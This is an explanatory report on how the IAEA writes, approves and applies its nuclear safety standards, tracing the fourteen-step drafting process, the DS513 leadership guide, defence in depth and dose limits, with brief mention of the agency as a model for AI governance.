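# The IAEA's nuclear safety standards: how they are made, applied and enforced, and what could carry over to AI

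## What the IAEA does about nuclear safety, and why states wanted common rules

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and checks that states do not use it to make weapons. It also writes safety standards, which most states treat as the reference for building, running and regulating nuclear plants safely. National authorities license reactors, fine their owners and shut them down under national law, and the agency can do none of these things. Its standards bind a state only where the state has adopted them or accepted the agency's help. Politicians, companies and scholars who want an international body for artificial intelligence often name the IAEA as the model. They may mean its weapons inspections or its safety standards, which are separate systems with very different powers.

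### The agency and its mandate

US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953. Eighty-two states negotiated the agency's founding treaty, the Statute, in 1956, and seventy signed it on 26 October of that year. Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), in *Atoms for Peace*, called it "a truly remarkable result" that every state at the conference supported the text, given what atomic energy meant for security. The Statute took effect on 29 July 1957. By September 2026 the agency had 182 member states.

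All member states meet once a year as the General Conference, where each has one vote. Between those meetings, the 35-state Board of Governors runs the agency. Under the IAEA Statute, the outgoing Board picks the ten member states most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced state in any region not represented among those ten. The General Conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms. The leading nuclear states therefore always have seats on the Board, which approves the most important safety standards.

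The IAEA's staff, called the Secretariat, work under a Director General, who has been Rafael Grossi since 2019. There are more than 2,500 of them, according to Peri Lynne Johnson, the agency's legal adviser, in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's textbook *Principles and Practice of International Nuclear Law* (2022). One of the six departments handles safety and security, and another handles safeguards. Staff may not take instructions from any government, but governments care about who is appointed. In November 2026, Ukraine denounced Grossi's proposal to make the deputy head of Russia's nuclear regulator a deputy director general, according to the Associated Press' *Ukraine criticizes IAEA plan to appoint Russian official to senior post* (2026).

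The agency's authority to set safety standards comes from a single paragraph of its Statute, Article III.A.6, which allows it to establish or adopt standards "for protection of health and minimization of danger to life and property". The agency applies them to its own operations and to operations that use materials, equipment or information it has supplied. It can apply them to other operations only on request, either from the parties to an agreement between states or from a single state for its own activities. The paragraph does not require a state to follow the standards if it has neither taken the agency's help nor asked for them to be applied. Article III.D also obliges the agency to respect the sovereign rights of states in everything it does.

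Where the agency does supply a project, Article XII of the Statute gives it strong powers. It may examine a reactor's design for compliance with health and safety standards, prescribe safety measures, and send inspectors with access "at all times to all places and data". If the state does not correct a breach, the Board can suspend the assistance and call for the materials back, and it must report the breach to the UN Security Council. The drafters expected the agency to become a large supplier, taking in nuclear material from some states and providing it to others. It never fully took on that role, as Johnson explains in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency textbook, so most of the occasions for compulsory safety rules never arose. It now supplies mainly technical assistance. Under rules from 1979, operations that use this assistance must apply the agency's safety standards where relevant. The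 programme supported 147 countries and territories at the end of 2019, though much of its work concerns medicine, farming and water rather than reactors.

### Safety, security and safeguards

Nuclear specialists distinguish between safety, security and safeguards. Safety means preventing accidents, such as a relief valve sticking open and letting cooling water escape from a reactor. Security means preventing theft and sabotage, for example by locking up a hospital's radioactive source. Safeguards are checks that nuclear material stays out of weapons. Inspectors are supposed to notice if a government moves enriched uranium from its power programme to a secret bomb programme. Safeguards are therefore a check on the state itself, which partly explains why states agreed to let outsiders in.

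The agency's compulsory inspections are part of its safeguards work. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons makes them compulsory by requiring every party without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the agency. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, used nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals.

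Even where inspection is compulsory, a state can break its obligation and refuse, and the inspectors cannot force their way in. Iran is the current example. The agency has had no access to key Iranian sites since the war of June 2025, according to nuclear-news' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The fate of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, fairly close to weapons grade, remains uncertain.

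The IAEA has no comparable inspection system for safety. Teams of experts visit plants and regulators when a state invites them, and make recommendations. This was deliberate. In May 1986, less than a month after the Chernobyl accident, Director General Hans Blix told the Board that he was not proposing "a system of safety inspections in any way parallel to the safeguards".

Safety and security overlap in practice. Controls on who may enter a plant serve both, and the IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006), the document at the top of the safety standards, requires that neither set of measures compromise the other. For example, a door that keeps saboteurs out must still let an operator through to a valve. The two also overlap in war, when an armed conflict can create the danger of a reactor accident. The Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine, under Russian control since early in the invasion,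 is not operating, but its fuel still needs cooling, which requires electricity. In June 2026 the plant lost its external power supply for the tenth time, and, according to UN News' *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026), the agency worked with Russia and Ukraine on a seventh local truce so that crews could make repairs.

### Who is responsible for a reactor

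The operator, the organisation that holds a plant's licence, bears the prime responsibility for its safety. It keeps that responsibility for the life of the plant and cannot delegate it, although designers, manufacturers and contractors also have duties. If a plant has no licence, the IAEA principles hold whoever is responsible for the plant responsible for its safety. In practice, the operator trains the staff, writes the procedures, verifies the design and controls the radioactive material and waste.

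The regulator is the national authority that licenses and inspects the plant. The burden of proof is on the operator, which must satisfy the regulator that its safety measures are adequate before it may build and start a plant. If the plant runs for decades, the operator must do so again as equipment ages and knowledge changes.

The state passes the laws and creates the regulator. It has to give the regulator legal authority, competent people and money, and keep it free of undue pressure from the industry or anyone else. This independence is hardest to protect where the state owns the reactors. In that case, the principles call for a clear separation between the branch of government that runs them and the branch that regulates them.

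The agency stands outside this chain. It writes the standards, trains people, and reviews plants and regulators on request. The IAEA's *Factsheets and FAQs* (2011), published three months after the Fukushima accident, states that every nation using nuclear technology is responsible for nuclear safety, and that operators are ultimately responsible for their own facilities. A weakness of this arrangement is that it depends on an independent and competent national regulator, which the agency can recommend but cannot create.

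### Treaties and standards

Treaties bind the states that join them, and a state that breaks one incurs responsibility under international law, whereas safety standards are recommendations. Government negotiators write treaties, while experts do most of the drafting of standards and member states comment on the drafts. Standards come in three tiers. Safety Fundamentals contain the principles, Safety Requirements set out what has to happen to protect people, and Safety Guides give advice on how to meet the requirements. The agency had 134 standards in print in March 2024, according to *Overview of the IAEA Safety Standards* (Delattre, 2024), written by the head of its standards section.

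According to their preface, the *Fundamental Safety Principles* bind only the IAEA in its own operations and states in operations that the agency assists, although the frequent use of "must" can make them read like law. Everyone else may choose whether to adopt them. Many states copy the standards into their own regulations, which makes them compulsory under national law.

Binding texts can also be less strict than non-binding ones. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, a treaty on warning other countries, lets the state where an accident happens judge whether it matters to anyone else. Stephen Burns, a former chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, wonders in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency textbook whether the Soviet Union would have reported Chernobyl had the treaty been in force. Another nuclear lawyer, Carlton Stoiber, complained of its "weasel words".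 States seem willing to accept text that is either precise or binding, but much less willing to accept text that is both.

### Accidents and the case for common rules

Why accept common rules at all? Governments guard their control over nuclear power closely, and Blix took care in his 1986 speech to reassure them that they "alone exercise the power to enforce". He added, though, that international arrangements might require them to meet minimum standards. Two considerations pulled states that way. Radioactive material crosses borders, and an accident in one country damages the nuclear industry in all the others. (Common standards also make it easier to trade in nuclear equipment and materials, a smaller motive but a steady one.)

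Neither consideration had much influence in the early decades. The agency published its first safety standard, on handling radioisotopes, in 1958. It kept publishing non-binding texts through the 1960s and 1970s, while each state regulated its own reactors.

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The instruments wrongly showed it as closed, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. The release was small, equivalent to a dose of about one millisievert at the site boundary, but the accident affected politics as far away as Sweden, where it strengthened opposition to nuclear power. After a referendum in 1980, Sweden froze its nuclear programme and planned to phase out its existing reactors.

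Three Mile Island also exposed a more practical reason for states to work together. The same kind of valve had already stuck open, with the same misleading readings, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the Beznau plant in Switzerland. Operators there recognised the fault in time, but the staff at Three Mile Island had never heard of either event, and the US regulator learned of Beznau only after the accident. States responded with a shared system for reporting incidents, which the agency extended in 1983 to its members with nuclear power, and with the first international teams to review how plants operate. The agency also issued guidelines in 1984 and 1985 on warning and helping other countries in an emergency, but neither these nor the other measures were treaties.

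On 26 April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test. It released radioactive material into the air for about ten days, the largest uncontrolled release from any civilian installation. Wind carried some of the material to Scandinavia and other parts of Europe, and raised radiation readings in Sweden revealed the accident before the Soviet government had told anyone abroad. After that, it was hard to argue that reactor safety was purely a domestic matter.

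By the end of September 1986 states had adopted two treaties, one on early notification of accidents and one on emergency assistance. Burns gives several reasons for the speed, including that negotiators put off the contentious question of how safe a reactor should be and could start from guidelines the agency had issued after Three Mile Island. States did not adopt a treaty on safety itself until the Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994, which covers land-based civil nuclear power plants. A sister treaty on spent fuel and radioactive waste followed in 1997. As in 1986, the drafters of the 1994 treaty started from a non-binding text, the agency's Safety Fundamentals for nuclear installations, and based the treaty's obligations on its principles.

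Different fields had different procedures for drafting standards, and some of the resulting standards were inconsistent with each other. Delattre recounts that in August 1995 the Secretariat presented the Board with a single procedure for all the standards and a matching set of committees to review the drafts. In 2006 the Board approved the ten principles that replaced three separate sets of fundamentals.

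In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The treaties, standards and review visits were all in place by then, and Japan was a rich country with long experience of nuclear power. No significant radioactive release reached other countries, but the accident still damaged the nuclear industry abroad, and Germany swiftly decided to abandon nuclear energy. That September all 151 IAEA member states endorsed a twelve-point action plan. Some governments proposed amending the safety treaties, but no amendment passed, and states revised the standards and strengthened the reviews instead. In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency textbook, Burns defends this as the more productive course because it kept attention on technical criteria and on protecting the public. He may well be right, but this course also bound governments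 least.

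## How an IAEA safety standard is written and approved

An IAEA safety standard begins as a formal proposal and passes through fourteen steps before publication. The agency's staff write the proposal and the drafts, committees of national officials review them, and every member state may comment. All three tiers of standards follow the same procedure, except that Safety Guides do not need the Board of Governors' approval.

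### The fourteen steps

IAEA staff work from a manual, *Step by Step Preparation and Review Process* (2020), which gives a minimum time for each step. In the table below, the technical officer is the staff member in charge of a text, and the internal committee is the group of agency staff who check the text before it goes to the review committees.

| Step | Who acts | What goes in | What comes out | Minimum time |
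|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposal | Technical officer | Feedback on an existing standard, or an analysis of gaps | Draft proposal | 1 month |
| 2. Internal check | Internal committee | Draft proposal | Proposal ready for the review committees | 2 weeks |
| 3. Committee review of the proposal | Review committees | Proposal | Proposal with the committees' changes | 3 months |
| 4. Commission review of the proposal | Commission on Safety Standards | Revised proposal | Approved proposal | 2.5 months |
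| 5. Drafting | Technical officer and outside experts | Approved proposal | First full draft | 2–12 months |
| 6. Internal check | Internal committee and a standards specialist | First draft | Draft ready for the review committees | 1 month |
| 7. First committee review | Review committees | Draft | Draft for member states | 3 months |
| 8. Consultation | Member states | Draft | Comments | 5–7 months |
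| 9. Replies | Technical officer | Comments | Revised draft and a reply to each comment | 1 month |
| 10. Internal check | Internal committee and a standards specialist | Revised draft and replies | Checked draft | 2 months |
| 11. Second committee review | Review committees | Checked draft and replies | Text for editing | 2 months |
| 12. Editing and endorsement | Editors and the Commission | Text approved by the committees | Endorsed text | 4 months |
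| 13. Approval (Fundamentals and Requirements only) | Board of Governors | Endorsed text, translated | Approved standard | 3.5 months |
| 14. Publication | Editors and technical officer | Final text | Published standard | 1 month |

The proposal, or document preparation profile, must justify the project, define its scope and name the committees that will review it. If the technical officer later changes the scope or objective, the profile goes back through steps 2 to 4. States therefore agree on what a standard should cover before anyone drafts it. At almost every later check, reviewers can return the text for more work or end the project.

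In step 8 the agency sends all member states a diplomatic note in six languages and usually gives them 120 days to answer. Each government should consult its industry and experts and combine their views into one reply. The IAEA's *Explanatory Note* for a 2025 draft on running nuclear plants asked, among other things, whether the text reflected "the current consensus among specialists in the field". A comment must refer to a numbered paragraph and, where appropriate, offer replacement wording. The technical officer then marks it as accepted, accepted with changes or rejected in a table that has a column for the reason.

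States are supposed to raise all their points at this stage. In the second committee review, members should check only how the staff have dealt with the states' comments. According to the manual, there should be no new technical points by step 12.

The minimum times for the first five steps add up to 9 to 19 months, and steps 6 to 12, which end with the Commission's endorsement, take at least another 18 to 20. (The manual allows four months for step 12, although the two parts it lists add up to four and a half.) The minimum from first proposal to endorsement is therefore 27 to 39 months. The remaining steps bring the minimum to 28 to 40 months for a Safety Guide and 31.5 to 43.5 for a Safety Requirements text. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Global Safety Framework*, an article about a 2014 meeting, estimates that reaching endorsement takes up to five years. Scheduling probably explains some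 of the difference. The committees and the Commission normally meet only twice a year, and papers are due two months before a meeting, so a draft that misses the deadline can lose half a year.

The March 2020 version of the manual appears to be the latest. The Commission called for a review of the procedure in May 2025 and was still discussing changes that December.

### Who sits on the committees

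Five committees review safety standards, one each for nuclear safety, radiation safety, transport, waste and emergency preparedness. Under the IAEA's *Terms of Reference of the Safety Standards Committees*, any member state may nominate a senior representative to each. The head of the agency's safety and security department then appoints the nominees for the term, currently 2024 to 2026. A state can instead name a corresponding member, who receives all the papers and sends written comments but does not generally attend meetings.

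Representatives should consult within their own countries and present a national view. Meetings are in English, and states normally pay their own costs, which probably keeps some poorer countries from taking part. The nuclear safety committee had 57 states and eight international organisations in its 2021–2023 term (Gandhi, 2024, *End of Term Report*). Those states were about a third of the agency's members.

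A sixth body, the Nuclear Security Guidance Committee, does similar work for security. Its 27th meeting, in 2025, drew 74 participants from 49 countries and five organisations, according to WNTI's *Chair's report* (2025). The safety and security committees also review each other's drafts when those drafts affect their own field. A small Interface Group, with members from both sides, identifies which drafts need this review.

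The Commission on Safety Standards sits above the committees. It has 25 members from the regulators of 25 countries, according to Spain's regulator, CSN (2025), and the head of the Swiss regulator chaired its December 2025 meeting. States nominate candidates. Under the IAEA's *Terms of Reference Commission on Safety Standards*, the Director General appoints the members for four years, considering regional balance, and picks the chair. The Commission settles disputes that the committees refer to it. Its members are responsible for nuclear rules in their own countries, so they often endorse texts that their own staff will have to work with.

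### What consensus means in practice

The terms of reference of the committees and the Commission contain no voting rules. Agreement comes about through the table of comments. The technical officer first decides whether to accept a comment, and a state that dislikes the decision can raise the matter again in committee, then in the Commission. If two committees disagree, their chairs try to work out a solution. The Commission can approve the final edited text by silence if the editing was not finished in time for its meeting. Consensus here seems to require only that nobody objects strongly enough to pursue the objection further, not that everyone is in favour.

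The IAEA decides case by case whether to invite industry bodies as observers. Observers may attend meetings and comment on drafts, but if their comments in the consultation conflict with a state's, the state's take precedence. Everyone else has to submit comments through a government. Anyone can read the committees' website, but only committee members can upload comments.

Observers can still have a good deal of influence. The World Nuclear Transport Institute (WNTI), which represents companies that ship radioactive material, followed the latest revision of the transport regulations from November 2021 to publication in December 2025. In WNTI's *SSR-6 (Rev. 2): Regulations for the Safe Transport of Radioactive Material* (2025), its consultant Pierre Malésys reports that the revision included a significant number of WNTI's proposals, and no proposal that WNTI considered inappropriate. This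 is a lobby's account of its own success, and some of its proposals only clarified the wording. But it suggests that an observer with technical knowledge and patience can get much of what it wants.

The process requires patience. Malésys attended his first IAEA meeting in 1993, on how to classify material with low radioactivity for its mass. In November 2025, the transport committee agreed that the question still needed more work.

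### Why the Board approves some standards and the Director General issues others

The Board of Governors approves Safety Fundamentals and Safety Requirements. The Director General issues Safety Guides once the Commission has found them suitable. The probable reason for the difference is that states are most likely to copy Fundamentals and Requirements into their own regulations, so governments have good reason to want final approval over them.

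A guide matters less to them, because operators and regulators can meet the requirements in other ways. There are also many more guides, most of them highly technical. If the Board had to approve each one, every guide would take at least three and a half months longer, including two months for translation, and the governors would probably have little to add to what the regulators had already agreed.

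### One guide from proposal to publication

DS513 is the working number of a guide on leadership, management and culture for safety, which replaces a guide from 2006. It covers, for example, whether managers encourage staff to report problems and whether anyone acts on the reports. The German technical safety organisation GRS lists the reasons for the new guide in *DS513*, including the lessons of Fukushima and a lack of advice on leadership for non-nuclear facilities.

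The proposal for the guide, the IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2019), dates from December 2019. The committees reviewed it twice but did not receive the first full draft until 2024. In the committees' comments that May (IAEA, 2024), Finland suggested that the guide cover both safety and security, and that the agency publish the same content in both series. The guide remained a safety guide. Later in 2024 the agency sent the draft to member states with its usual *Explanatory Note*.

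One dispute, over an appendix to the draft, lasted almost to the end. The appendix described an organisation with a strong safety culture, for example one whose employees stop and seek advice when uncertain. An appendix has the same status as the main text of a standard, whereas an annex only provides examples or background and cannot contain recommendations. IAEA staff had based the appendix on a 2020 working document with a notice on its cover against citing it as an official publication.

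Germany proposed changes to the appendix during the consultation. The staff rejected all of them, saying that the parties involved had already agreed on the wording. The comments from the next round, in May 2025, are in the IAEA's *Form for Comments*. Germany asked the staff to consider its comments individually or else turn the appendix into an annex. Saudi Arabia also wanted an annex. Japan pointed out that the text described a good safety culture without recommending anything. It offered a version rewritten as recommendations and suggested an annex if the agency did not want that version. The staff changed "may" to "should" in an introductory sentence but left the rest of the appendix as it was.

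Japan repeated its request when the draft reached the Commission in November 2025, adding that the agency's drafting rules forbid references to working documents without the IAEA logo. The IAEA's *Leadership, Management and Culture for Safety* (2025) records that the staff accepted the change. The description of a good safety culture can therefore stay in the publication as background, but no longer as part of the standard.

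Most of the other comments at that stage were less important. Argentina sent 20 of the 23, including one on whether feedback should be "candid" or "honest". By March 2026, the IAEA list of drafts showed DS513 at step 14, publication, more than six years after the proposal.

### Standards for new kinds of reactor

Most reactor standards grew out of experience with large water-cooled plants. Developers now want to build small modular reactors, assembled largely from factory-made units, and reactors cooled by gas, liquid metal or molten salt. Regulators have little or no operating experience with many of these designs, which makes it hard to reach a consensus based on experience.

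The agency first reviewed how far its existing standards fit small and non-water-cooled reactors. The review, published in 2023, found much of the text applicable but also identified gaps. The agency issued it as a Safety Report, which informs readers but is not a safety standard. Under the long-term plan that the Commission approved in May 2025 (IAEA, 2025), any new subject needs "a certain level of maturity" before work on a guide begins, and until then the agency should consider a Safety Report or something similar. Regulators get advice sooner this way, but without the backing from member states that a standard has.

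Work on a full guide has been slow. The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2022) proposed one on how to demonstrate the safety of innovative reactor technology, citing growing interest in small reactors. The IAEA's *Draft standards posted for official comment by Member States* lists 1 August 2025 as the deadline for states to comment. In March 2026, four years after the proposal, IAEA staff were still working through the comments.

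The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2025) proposes a larger project, a full revision of the 2016 design requirements for nuclear power plants. The proposal was at step 4 when the Commission met in March 2026. If the Commission approved it then, the remaining steps would take at least 24.5 to 36.5 months, so the new requirements could hardly appear before the spring of 2028.

One way to avoid such delays is to write requirements that do not depend on a particular design. Under the long-term plan, technical requirements should be high-level and "technology inclusive" where possible. For example, a rule that a plant must be able to remove heat from its fuel makes sense for any coolant, unlike a rule about water pumps. General rules last longer, but they leave more detail to guides and national regulators. Even then, some existing rules may not fit every design. The transport committee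 has been discussing how its regulations would apply to reactors that move from place to place, according to WNTI's *IAEA TRANSSC 51 Meeting Report Approved*.

The agency also runs the Nuclear Harmonization and Standardization Initiative, which brings regulators and companies together so that developers do not have to redesign a reactor for every country. The initiative does not write safety standards, but its regulators produce technical documents that Gandhi thinks may eventually affect them. Slides published by the US regulator, the NRC, list nine topics for the industry side in 2025 and 2026, including the use of mass-produced industrial parts in nuclear plants and the approval of components that buyers must order long in advance. The group working on component approval questioned selected regulators in 2023, issued a working paper in 2024 and sent a wider questionnaire about national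 practices in 2025.

That second topic had also come up in the comments on DS513. ENISS, which represents European nuclear operators, wanted the guide to let operators accept suppliers of such parts without nuclear-specific requirements where appropriate. The staff refused, partly because the guide covers every kind of facility and the document ENISS relied on covered only power plants. Industry can also pursue this aim through the initiative.

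### Does consensus make the standards slow and weak?

Critics often say that consensus takes years and produces whatever text the least ambitious participant will accept. DS513 looks like good evidence that the process is slow. It took about six years to reach the Commission, even though the nuclear safety committee's 2024 report recommended keeping it as the top priority.

But most of that time passed before member states saw a draft. The committees reviewed the first full text more than four years after the proposal. The guide reached the Commission 18 months later, close to the manual's minimum of 14 to 16 months for steps 8 to 12. So once governments were commenting, the guide moved almost as fast as the rules allow. Gandhi mentions delays during the 2021–2023 term and recommends better programme management, which suggests organisation was a large part of the problem. The need for agreement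 may also have contributed, since the committees had to review the proposal twice.

The Commission now wants to shorten the procedure. At its December 2025 meeting, it supported replacing the two rounds of review with one, cutting the comment period from 120 days to 60, and using AI to process documents, according to the Russian regulator, Rostechnadzor (2025). By the manual's minimum times, dropping steps 10 and 11 and halving the comment period would save about six months. This would not have sped up DS513 much, because most of its delay came earlier. The shorter comment period would also be hard on small regulators, who would have two months to read a long technical text in English, consult within their countries and agree on a reply.

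States and industry sometimes weaken the texts. ENISS persuaded the staff to remove "all" from a recommendation that managers seek the support of all individuals in the organisation. It also got "where appropriate" added to a recommendation on checking whether corrective actions had eliminated the root cause of a problem. ENISS reasonably argued that a minor fault does not need a full follow-up, but an operator can now decide for itself when to check. Germany wanted the guide to rule out delegating responsibility, and the staff replied that there was "No need to add what not to do".

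Other changes in the same round made the guide stricter. Finland successfully asked for a recommendation that decisions affecting safety be documented and traceable. Several German additions were rejected only because the guide already covered the point elsewhere. Similarly, the 2025 edition of the transport regulations relaxes a limit on how much the radiation at the surface of some packages may rise after testing, but it also requires applicants to consider ageing for every package that needs approval. The comments on DS513 support a narrower criticism, that consensus tends to make recommendations vaguer. This is a particular risk in a guide about management, which contains few numbers.

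Defenders of consensus reply that states adopt standards they have helped to write. Most member states use the standards as a reference for their own regulations, according to CSN (2026), and it seems plausible that a regulator who helped negotiate a text finds it easier to defend at home. It is hard to know how much of the adoption this explains, because a country new to nuclear power, with few experts of its own, might copy the agency's standards however they were written.

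Even so, a stricter text would achieve little if governments ignored it. The long search for agreement is therefore much easier to justify for subjects that change slowly, such as how to manage a plant, than for new reactors, where a regulator may have to decide on an application before the standard exists.

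## What the standards require, followed from principle to power plant

The top tier of the safety standards consists of one objective, protecting people and the environment from ionising radiation, and ten general principles. The IAEA wrote them so that senior officials without technical training could understand them. The first three principles concern who keeps a plant safe: the operator, the state with its regulator, and managers, who must not let other demands override safety. The next three concern how much risk is acceptable. A facility must do more good than harm, its protection must be the best reasonably achievable, and no individual may bear an unacceptable risk. The seventh extends protection to people in other countries and to future generations. The last three cover preventing accidents, preparing for emergencies, and reducing radiation from unregulated sources, such as radon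 gas in homes or residues from old mines.

Safety Requirements turn the principles into obligations, using "shall". Seven of the fourteen volumes are general, and seven cover particular facilities or activities, such as power plants or transport. Safety Guides make up nearly all the rest of the series and use "should". This indicates agreement that the recommended measures, or equivalent ones, are necessary, so an operator who prefers another method would normally have to show that it works as well.

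### Defence in depth, from Vienna to Finland

Defence in depth appears in all three tiers, so it is a good rule to follow from top to bottom. Under the eighth principle, a plant needs several independent levels of protection, all of which would have to fail before anyone came to harm. The IAEA's *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, the design requirements of 2016, sets out five levels:

| Level | Purpose | Main means |
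|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults and abnormal operation | Sound design, high-quality construction, operating limits |
| 2 | Detect faults and return the plant to normal | Monitoring, control and protection systems |
| 3 | Control an accident before the core melts | Emergency cooling and other safety systems, mostly automatic |
| 4 | Limit the effects of a melted core | The containment, and equipment that protects it |
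| 5 | Limit the harm from a radioactive release | Emergency centres, plans and procedures |

Designers have to assume at each level that the previous one has failed. An operator may not keep running a plant with one level missing, even if the other four remain.

Under the design requirements, the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, must withstand extreme scenarios, including a core melt. An IAEA guide from 2024 explains how to design for this. Designers should choose a set of core-melt accidents severe enough to cover the milder ones, even though levels 1 to 3 make any such accident very unlikely. They should also provide several ways to limit the pressure in the containment, and vent gas to the outside only as a last resort.

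A similar rule is law in Finland. The *Regulation on the Safety of a Nuclear Power Plant* (2018), issued by the Finnish regulator STUK, requires a plant to have systems that stabilise and cool a molten core. The melt must also be extremely unlikely to come into direct contact with the structure that holds up the containment.

Finnish plants do this in different ways. At Loviisa, which has two Soviet-designed reactors, operators can flood the space around the reactor vessel to cool it from outside and keep the melt in. At Olkiluoto 3, a newer and much larger reactor, the melt would flow into a core catcher, a chamber where it would spread out and cool. Fortum, which owns Loviisa, says the plant also has a gas-tight steel containment, several parallel emergency cooling systems, and several independent power supplies for those systems.

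Member states also shape the IAEA's standards, which partly record what the more demanding regulators already expect. Loviisa had its flooding system years before the current IAEA design requirements existed, and the IAEA (2025) describes those requirements in its training slides as a reflection of licensing practice in most member states.

States also interpret the levels differently. Some put accidents with multiple failures but no core melt in level 3, as the Finnish regulation does, while others put them in level 4. The IAEA guide accepts both approaches, and the choice affects which analysis rules and radiation limits a state applies to those accidents.

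The wording about independence is weaker in the detailed requirements than in the principles. In the IAEA principles, the independent effectiveness of the levels is a "necessary element" of defence in depth. In the design requirements the levels must be independent "as far as is practicable", and in Finland as far as is reasonably achievable. Some weakening is unavoidable, since every level relies on the same site and often on the same staff. But independence failed at Fukushima Daiichi, where one tsunami flooded the backup generators and much of the electrical equipment, disabling cooling systems and instruments together. The 2016 design requirements include an extra margin against natural hazards worse than those the plant was designed for, and connections for mobile pumps and generators.

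### Goals and methods

A goal-setting rule states the result an operator must achieve, whereas a prescriptive rule states how to achieve it. For example, a goal-setting rule might require that a plant be able to cool its fuel after losing outside power, while a prescriptive rule might require two diesel generators of a certain size. The Finnish rule on molten cores sets a goal, which is why two such different designs can satisfy it.

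For example, US rules from 1974 prescribed how operators had to analyse a loss of cooling water. Operators had to assume that the fuel gave off 20 percent more heat after shutdown than a standard table predicted. Since 1988 they have been free to use realistic models instead, if they account for the uncertainty.

The IAEA's design requirements mostly set goals rather than specify equipment. The most basic goals are that a plant must, in every condition, control the nuclear reaction, remove heat from the fuel and confine radioactive material. Goals fit more designs than equipment rules would. They also keep responsibility with the operator, who could otherwise install exactly what a rule listed and then blame the rule for an accident. Countries presumably also find it easier to agree on goals than on specific equipment.

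The disadvantage is that somebody has to judge whether a design meets the goal. A regulator with hundreds of engineers can do this, but a small one may struggle, and might be better off with a list to check. Phrases such as "as far as is practicable" also let an operator argue that an expensive improvement is not practicable.

The standards are much more prescriptive for radioactive material that crosses borders. The transport regulations require a package for highly radioactive material to survive tests that include a nine-metre drop and half an hour in a fire at 800 °C. Unlike most reactors, a package may pass through several countries in a week, and shipping would be very difficult if each country judged its safety afresh.

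Finland is now moving further towards rules that set goals. According to STUK's *Plan for environmental assessment of regulations issued under the Nuclear Energy Act* (2025), the new rules should be less detailed and less tied to one technology, while the required level of safety stays the same. STUK plans 23 regulations, more than it has now, partly because the Finnish constitution requires a clearer separation between binding rules and advice. It aimed to finish the texts by the end of 2026. Small reactors are one reason for the reform, according to a 2024 STUK poster.

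### Dose limits and where they come from

Regulators can set numerical limits on radiation because it is unusually easy to measure. Instruments detect it at levels far below those known to cause harm, and a worker can wear a badge that records the dose. Different exposures can be compared in sieverts, a unit that adjusts the energy absorbed by the body for the type of radiation and the sensitivity of each organ. A millisievert is a thousandth of a sievert.

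Three international bodies contribute to the limits before they reach national law. The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), which the General Assembly set up in 1955, reviews the evidence on exposure and health, including long-running studies of survivors of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs, but does not set limits. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of experts founded in 1928, uses such evidence to recommend limits. The IAEA then writes them into its basic safety standards, whose current edition dates from 2014. *IAEA Safety Standards* (Colgan, Delattre and Pinak) notes that joint sponsorship with other international organisations helps such standards apply even in states outside the agency.

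For workers, the dose limit is an average of 20 millisieverts a year over five years, with no more than 50 in any single year. For the public it is 1 millisievert a year, although a higher dose in one year is allowed in special circumstances if the five-year average stays within the limit. Natural background radiation, which gives most people two or three millisieverts a year, does not count towards either limit. Doses that patients receive in treatment do not count either, because the patient benefits from the exposure. In an emergency, workers who have given informed consent may exceed the normal limit, up to a level fixed in advance.

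The ICRP uses a rounded estimate of 5 percent per sievert for the risk of fatal cancer. On that estimate, a year at the public limit adds a risk of about 1 in 20,000 (0.001 × 0.05), and a year at the workers' average limit adds about 1 in 1,000. The ICRP chose the workers' limit to keep the total dose over a full working life below about one sievert, which corresponds to a risk of about 5 percent. That risk is considerable, so neither the ICRP nor the IAEA regards doses at the limits as harmless.

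The principles on acceptable risk have to be applied together. A plant could bring large benefits overall while exposing a few workers to far too much radiation, which the dose limits prevent. But an operator could stay just below the limits and still expose people for no good reason, so operators also have to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and social factors into account.

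The weakest part of this reasoning is the evidence on low doses. By the estimate above, if 20,000 people each received one millisievert, there would be one additional fatal cancer on top of the several thousand that would occur anyway, which is too small a difference for any study to detect. The IAEA standards assume that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk. Critics argue that this overstates the danger and makes nuclear power needlessly expensive, and in May 2025 a US executive order directed the country's regulator to reconsider its reliance on the assumption. Defenders think it is a sensible precaution as long as nobody can demonstrate a safe threshold. Both sides can still measure the dose itself and agree on the result.

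### The safety case

A safety case is the documented argument, with evidence, that a plant is safe enough for a stated use. Under the IAEA design requirements, the safety analysis starts early in the design and becomes more detailed as the design does. People who did not do the original design work must check the analysis, and the documents must be clear enough for outsiders to evaluate.

The designer first lists the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, a fire, an earthquake or a mistake in the control room. The list has to include every foreseeable event that is fairly frequent or potentially serious, and the designer must give a technical justification for leaving one out. The designer then groups the events and analyses the worst in each group.

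Most of this analysis is deterministic: the analyst assumes an accident has started and calculates what happens next. For accidents that the safety systems must be able to handle, the analyst has to make pessimistic assumptions, including failures in those systems. A common test, the single failure criterion, requires a group of safety equipment to do its job even if any one part fails. For rarer and more complicated accidents, the 2024 guide on defence in depth allows realistic assumptions.

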